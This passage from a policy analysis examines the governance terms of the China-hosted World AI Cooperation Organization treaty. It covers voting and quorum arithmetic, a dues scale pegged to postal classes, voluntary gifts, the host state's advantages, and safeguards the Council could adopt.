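Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI. According to Magliveras, it gives the organisation a platform for matching supply and demand among members, and tasks it with helping them build AI capacity and coordinating their AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards. WAICO would also encourage open-source AI and cooperate with the UN.

These tasks conflict. A company could sell its product to a member through the platform while WAICO was coordinating the standards that the product had to meet. Chinese companies would probably be among the main suppliers because, as SESEC notes, most of the other members have limited technological capabilities. Whoever runs the platform should therefore have no part in the work on standards.

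The agreement creates only two organs, a Council of the member states and a Secretariat. The Council makes decisions in plenary sessions and elects its chair at an annual plenary, "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". Magliveras points out that the agreement doesn't define the chair's powers but leaves them to the Council's rules of procedure. Most UN agencies have a smaller board that supervises staff between assemblies, but the agreement doesn't create one. The Secretariat could therefore work for most of the year without close supervision, in a city of the country that hosts it and will probably be its main funder. The Council may create subsidiary bodies, and a sensible first one would be an elected board that meets every two or three months.

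### How many votes a decision needs

Article 7 sets the quorum for a plenary session at two-thirds of all member states. Members first try to reach consensus. If they cannot do so "after every effort has been exhausted", a proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the members present and voting.

Magliveras calculates that any 13 of the original 29 signatories could pass a decision, and that in a body of three members one vote would be enough. Both figures are too low unless somebody abstains. The quorum is two-thirds of the members, or 20 of 29, and a proposal needs a two-thirds majority, or 14 votes if all 20 vote. If one of the 20 abstains, and the rules follow the usual practice of not counting abstentions as votes, 13 of 19 is enough. In a body of three, the quorum is two, and both must agree unless one abstains.

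| Members | Quorum | Votes to pass at the quorum | Votes to pass if all members vote | Votes to block if all members vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

The rule gives each of the 38 members one vote, so China gains no extra votes by paying more. If every member voted, China would need 12 allies to block a proposal.

Attendance also affects budget votes. With only the minimum quorum present, 18 states could adopt a budget for all 38 members, and China would need only eight allies to block it. As host, China can always attend, but a small African ministry may have no staff in Shanghai and no money for travel. The Council could reduce this advantage by allowing members to vote remotely and by using dues to send one delegate from each of the poorest members.

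The attempt to reach consensus could give China more power than its single vote does. The wording that Magliveras quotes sets no time limit, and it is unclear who decides when members have tried hard enough. If the chair keeps the talks going, a member that objects to a budget can delay it indefinitely, and the others will be more patient with the largest contributor. The rules of procedure should set a deadline, such as the 60 days that Intelsat's members allowed.

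### A body with three members

The Chicago Convention, which created ICAO, needed 26 ratifications, half the number of its signatories. Governments ran a provisional organisation in the meantime, so the high threshold did not delay the work. WAICO needs only three ratifications out of 38. Magliveras warns that if few other states follow, the result could be close to a bilateral arrangement.

The low threshold also affects states that join later. The Council adopts the financial regulations and the scale of dues, and it will need rules of procedure before it can do much else. If it does all this with three members, two of them could set terms that the other 35 states have not discussed. Later members could change those terms, but in a body of 38, any 13 states could block the change. The first members could avoid this by making their early decisions provisional. For example, every rule adopted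 before the twentieth ratification could expire a year after that ratification unless the larger Council renewed it.

A quick start would let WAICO open an office and begin training people while parliaments elsewhere are still debating the agreement. These tasks need only a small temporary budget, not a permanent scale of dues or a full term for the head of the Secretariat.

### China's share of the dues

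Article 9 requires the Council to set dues on a scale based on each member's contribution class in the Universal Postal Union, where a member in the top class pays 50 times as much as one in the one-unit class. The Council may also consider economic development and capacity to pay. Magliveras finds it hard to see why the founders chose this model. One explanation is that China's economy is larger than those of all the other known founders combined, so an uncapped formula based on national income would have made China pay most of the budget.

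Each founder's exact share depends on its postal class and any adjustment the Council makes. The table shows China's share under a range of assumptions, the highest being that China is in the union's top class of 50 units.

| Average units paid by each other member | 38 members, China pays 50 units | 38 members, China pays 25 units | 3 members, China pays 50 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 40% | 96% |
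| 3 | 31% | 18% | 89% |
| 5 | 21% | 12% | 83% |
| 10 | 12% | 6% | 71% |

Many of the founders are poor, so the lower averages seem more likely, although Russia, Brazil and a few others could raise them. With all 38 members, China's share of dues under the postal classes might be near or below the UN's 22 per cent ceiling, or it might be more than half; the agreement guarantees neither. If the Council reduces dues for members with limited capacity to pay, China's share will rise further.

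The three-member case is the most worrying. Under Article 7, the two smaller members could pass a budget against China's vote, but China would owe more than 70 per cent of it in every case. They could hardly use that power, because they could not replace China's money. China would have good reason to insist on consensus until more states had joined.

Using postal classes also makes WAICO's finances depend on another organisation's decisions. The Universal Postal Union's *Decisions of the 2025 Dubai Congress* (2025) contains new amendments to the union's General Regulations, and later congresses may amend them again. If a government moved to a lower class because its postal service was short of money, its WAICO dues would fall too. WAICO's Council should fix each member's class for three years at a time and vote on any change.

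### Money from outside the dues

WAICO may also accept money from governments, international organisations, companies, individuals and other entities. According to Magliveras, Article 9 requires the Council to approve the contribution and forbids any contribution that would in any way restrict, distort or alter WAICO's purposes or functions. These rules are stricter than those at many UN bodies, where the secretariat accepts most gifts on its own.

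The conditions may not apply to gifts from members. Magliveras presumes that "governments" here means those of non-members. If so, the agreement regulates a donation from Norway but not an extra donation from China, even though China's is much more likely to make WAICO dependent on one funder.

Suppose that dues bring in $20 million a year and that China's share is 21 per cent, or $4.3 million. If China also gave $10 million on top of its dues, it would supply 48 per cent of total income, and a gift of $20 million would raise that to 61 per cent. A gift of about $11.5 million, which is small compared with China's UN dues, would be enough to reach half. The postal classes would therefore do little to limit China's share of total income unless the financial regulations also applied to members' gifts.

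The effect of the clause against distortion depends on who interprets it. The Council would judge each gift, and it would also want the money. A gift can fit WAICO's purposes and still change its priorities. For example, a $10 million gift from a company to train officials to use its models would serve the aim of building capacity, but it might leave the Secretariat with no time for work on risks. The regulations could make the clause more precise by prohibiting conditions on appointments, procurement or the content of standards. A member should also not vote on its own gift or on one from a company it controls.

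In his description of Article 9, Magliveras mentions no cap on a donor's share, no limit on earmarking and no duty to publish gifts. He also doesn't mention a rule like WHO's against taking money from companies with a commercial interest in the project. WAICO needs such a rule more than most bodies do, because companies that sell through its platform could also pay for its training and its meetings on standards.

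The last source of money is "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects". Magliveras takes this to mean that WAICO may provide paid services to members and others. Charging governments for advice would be fairly harmless. But if WAICO took a commission on deals made through the platform, it would earn more when members bought more AI, which would give it a reason not to warn them against a product. The Council could avoid this by charging a flat fee to use the platform.

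### What the host state gains

China would have advantages as the host even if it gave no voluntary money, including some that all hosts have. A secretariat usually hires clerks, drivers and technicians locally, and professionals who already live nearby find it easier to apply. Diplomats from the host state can also visit the office any day.

The country that hosts an international organization controls who can enter for its meetings. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, who wanted to address the UN General Assembly in New York. The Assembly moved its debate to Geneva to hear him. In 2025 the United States refused a visa to his successor, Mahmoud Abbas, who spoke by video instead. WAICO will need an agreement with China that guarantees entry to every delegate and expert WAICO invites. This might require China to admit officials from governments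 with which it is in dispute. WAICO will also need the power to meet in another country.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, and the Chinese government blocks many foreign websites. Staff in Shanghai might therefore find it easier to test, recommend and teach Chinese systems than American ones, even if nobody tells them to favour China. The host agreement should guarantee an unrestricted internet connection, but it could not oblige American companies to serve the office, so WAICO might also need a small technical office outside China.

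Premises and training places provided by China may be worth more than its dues. In the example with $20 million in dues, suppose China also provides a building worth $5 million a year and 500 training places at $8,000 each. Its contribution rises from $4.3 million to $13.3 million, or 46 per cent of all resources, before any cash gifts. Canada's experience of housing ICAO suggests that the building matters less for influence than the training places.

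Training has a more direct connection to WAICO's work. An official who spends three months at a Chinese university or company will probably learn on Chinese systems and make friends there. That official may later choose suppliers for a ministry or represent the country on the Council. None of this is improper, and the training may be excellent. China can also offer it without WAICO. Fudan University in Shanghai, for example, has its own visiting-scholar programme for developing countries (Wu 2026, *World AI Conference*). WAICO would add most if it spread the places among several countries and chose the trainees itself. If China ran the courses and selected the students, WAICO's name would make a national programme look multilateral.

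Article 17 lets a member leave with at least a year's notice and keeps its existing obligations in force. But if China left, WAICO would lose its premises as well as its largest payer, and China could presumably stop its gifts at once. The other members would consider this risk even if China never threatened to leave. Guaranteeing WAICO the use of its building for two or three years after the host gave notice would cost China little and would reassure the other members.

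### China's case and the founders' interests

*人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper *Economic Daily* (经济日报), argues that AI is developing quickly while its governance is fragmented and lags behind, and that developing countries are seriously under-represented. In *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 曹 and 孙 (2026) reported that a Foreign Ministry spokesman promised WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and training for developing countries, and said more states were welcome to join.

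The complaint about representation is partly justified. Rich countries have led much of the existing cooperation on AI, including the Global Partnership on AI, to which SESEC calls WAICO a counterpart oriented towards developing countries. But poorer states can also be heard at the UN, which already has a broadly international scientific panel on AI and a dialogue on AI governance. WAICO could still offer them help in building AI capacity, which the UN has struggled to fund. Guterres's proposed fund for this purpose still had no money in late November 2026, whereas China could start paying for courses at once.

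The founders' interests are easy to infer from the terms. A poor member would pay low dues and get an equal vote, a chance at training and technology, and the option of leaving after a year. It could still work with American companies and take part in UN bodies. Some governments may also have signed mainly to please Beijing, which would give them a reason to ratify slowly. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reports that Brazil sent Esther Dweck, its minister for management and innovation in public services, to the signing. The choice of minister might reflect an interest in using AI in government, but it is slim evidence.

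A state that joins for the training could end up adopting standards it did not particularly want. A charter that let members take the courses without adopting the standards would make that less likely. It would also show whether states want the standards for their own sake.

### The critics' case

Magliveras calls WAICO a project that one state devised and has so far carried out. He cites a Carnegie Endowment paper by A. Basu, which suggests that China will use the organisation's work to influence discussions at the UN. WAICO's 38 founders make up about a fifth of the UN's members, so a common position among them would have influence there.

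Countries routinely coordinate before UN meetings, and the European Union does so on almost every subject. If WAICO's members debate a position and agree on it, they are entitled to promote it. The objection would be stronger if a Secretariat dominated by Chinese staff drafted the position and members approved it without discussion because they depended on Chinese money. To tell the two situations apart, outsiders would need to see the drafts, the members' comments and any changes the Council made.

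SESEC compares WAICO to China's Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of infrastructure investment abroad, and leaves open whether members will have real pluralism or simply adopt Chinese-led standards. Members might adopt those standards without any pressure. If a ministry has bought one country's systems through WAICO's platform and trained its staff on them, it would find it expensive to adopt a standard that suits other systems. The same could happen with American technology, which many developing countries already rely on.

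The agreement's support for open-source AI could reduce this risk. A country that holds its own copy of a model can keep using it even if the supplier or the supplier's government withdraws support. The country may still depend on the supplier for updates, chips and skilled staff, so WAICO's training should teach people to adapt and replace models as well as operate them.

China promoted WAICO and hosts it, and the other leading AI powers are absent. These are good reasons to expect WAICO to depend on China, but they don't show how the other members will vote. The Council had taken no decisions when China ratified, so it is too early to conclude that China has captured the organization.

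### What the Council should settle first

SESEC reports that WAICO is still finalising its leadership and governance, so members can add most of the missing protections without reopening the agreement.

| Subject | The agreement provides | Rules the Council could add |
|---|---|---|
| Dues | A scale based on postal classes | A ceiling on one member's share; interest on late payment |
| Gifts | Council approval; no distortion of WAICO's purposes | The same approval for members' gifts; a cap that counts in-kind contributions |
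| Votes | Consensus, then two-thirds of those voting | A 60-day limit on seeking consensus; remote voting |
| Council chair | Election with regard to geographical balance | Defined powers; rotation among regions |
| Withdrawal | At least a year's notice; obligations remain | The same notice for large gifts; a reserve for core work |
| Entry into force | Three ratifications | An expiry date for early rules |

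The choice of the first head of the Secretariat may matter more than any of these rules, because that person will hire the original staff and write the first programme. The Council could agree that the first head will not be a Chinese national and will serve a single six-year term. This would exclude some well-qualified candidates, and China, which has done most of the work so far, might resist it. But it would cost less than replacing China's funding, and it would show other governments that China did not expect to run the organisation as well as host it.

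A ceiling on China's dues would be harder. If the postal classes put China at 40 per cent and the Council limited it to 22, the other 37 members would have to pay 30 per cent more to keep the same budget. Most are poorer than China and might reasonably refuse. It would be more realistic to have a smaller budget for standards and administration, paid from dues, and to confine Chinese gifts to separate training projects. WAICO could then keep its permanent staff if the gifts stopped.

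WAICO's first annual accounts should let readers check this arrangement. They should list what each member owed and paid, and the donor, purpose and conditions of every gift. A separate entry should state who provides WAICO's premises, computing power and training places, and how long WAICO would need to replace them. The accounts should also show the number of staff by nationality and identify those whose salaries a government or company still pays. For the platform, they should give the value of the deals it arranged and each supplier's home country.

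With that information, other governments could compare China's share of the dues with its share of all resources. If China paid 21 per cent of the dues but supplied 60 per cent of all resources, they would know that the postal classes had not limited WAICO's dependence on China. They should then examine how the Council handled proposals that China opposed. In the first few years there may be no such proposals, either because members agree or because nobody wants to submit one. Published drafts would help to show which explanation is right, so the Council should start keeping drafts at its first meeting.
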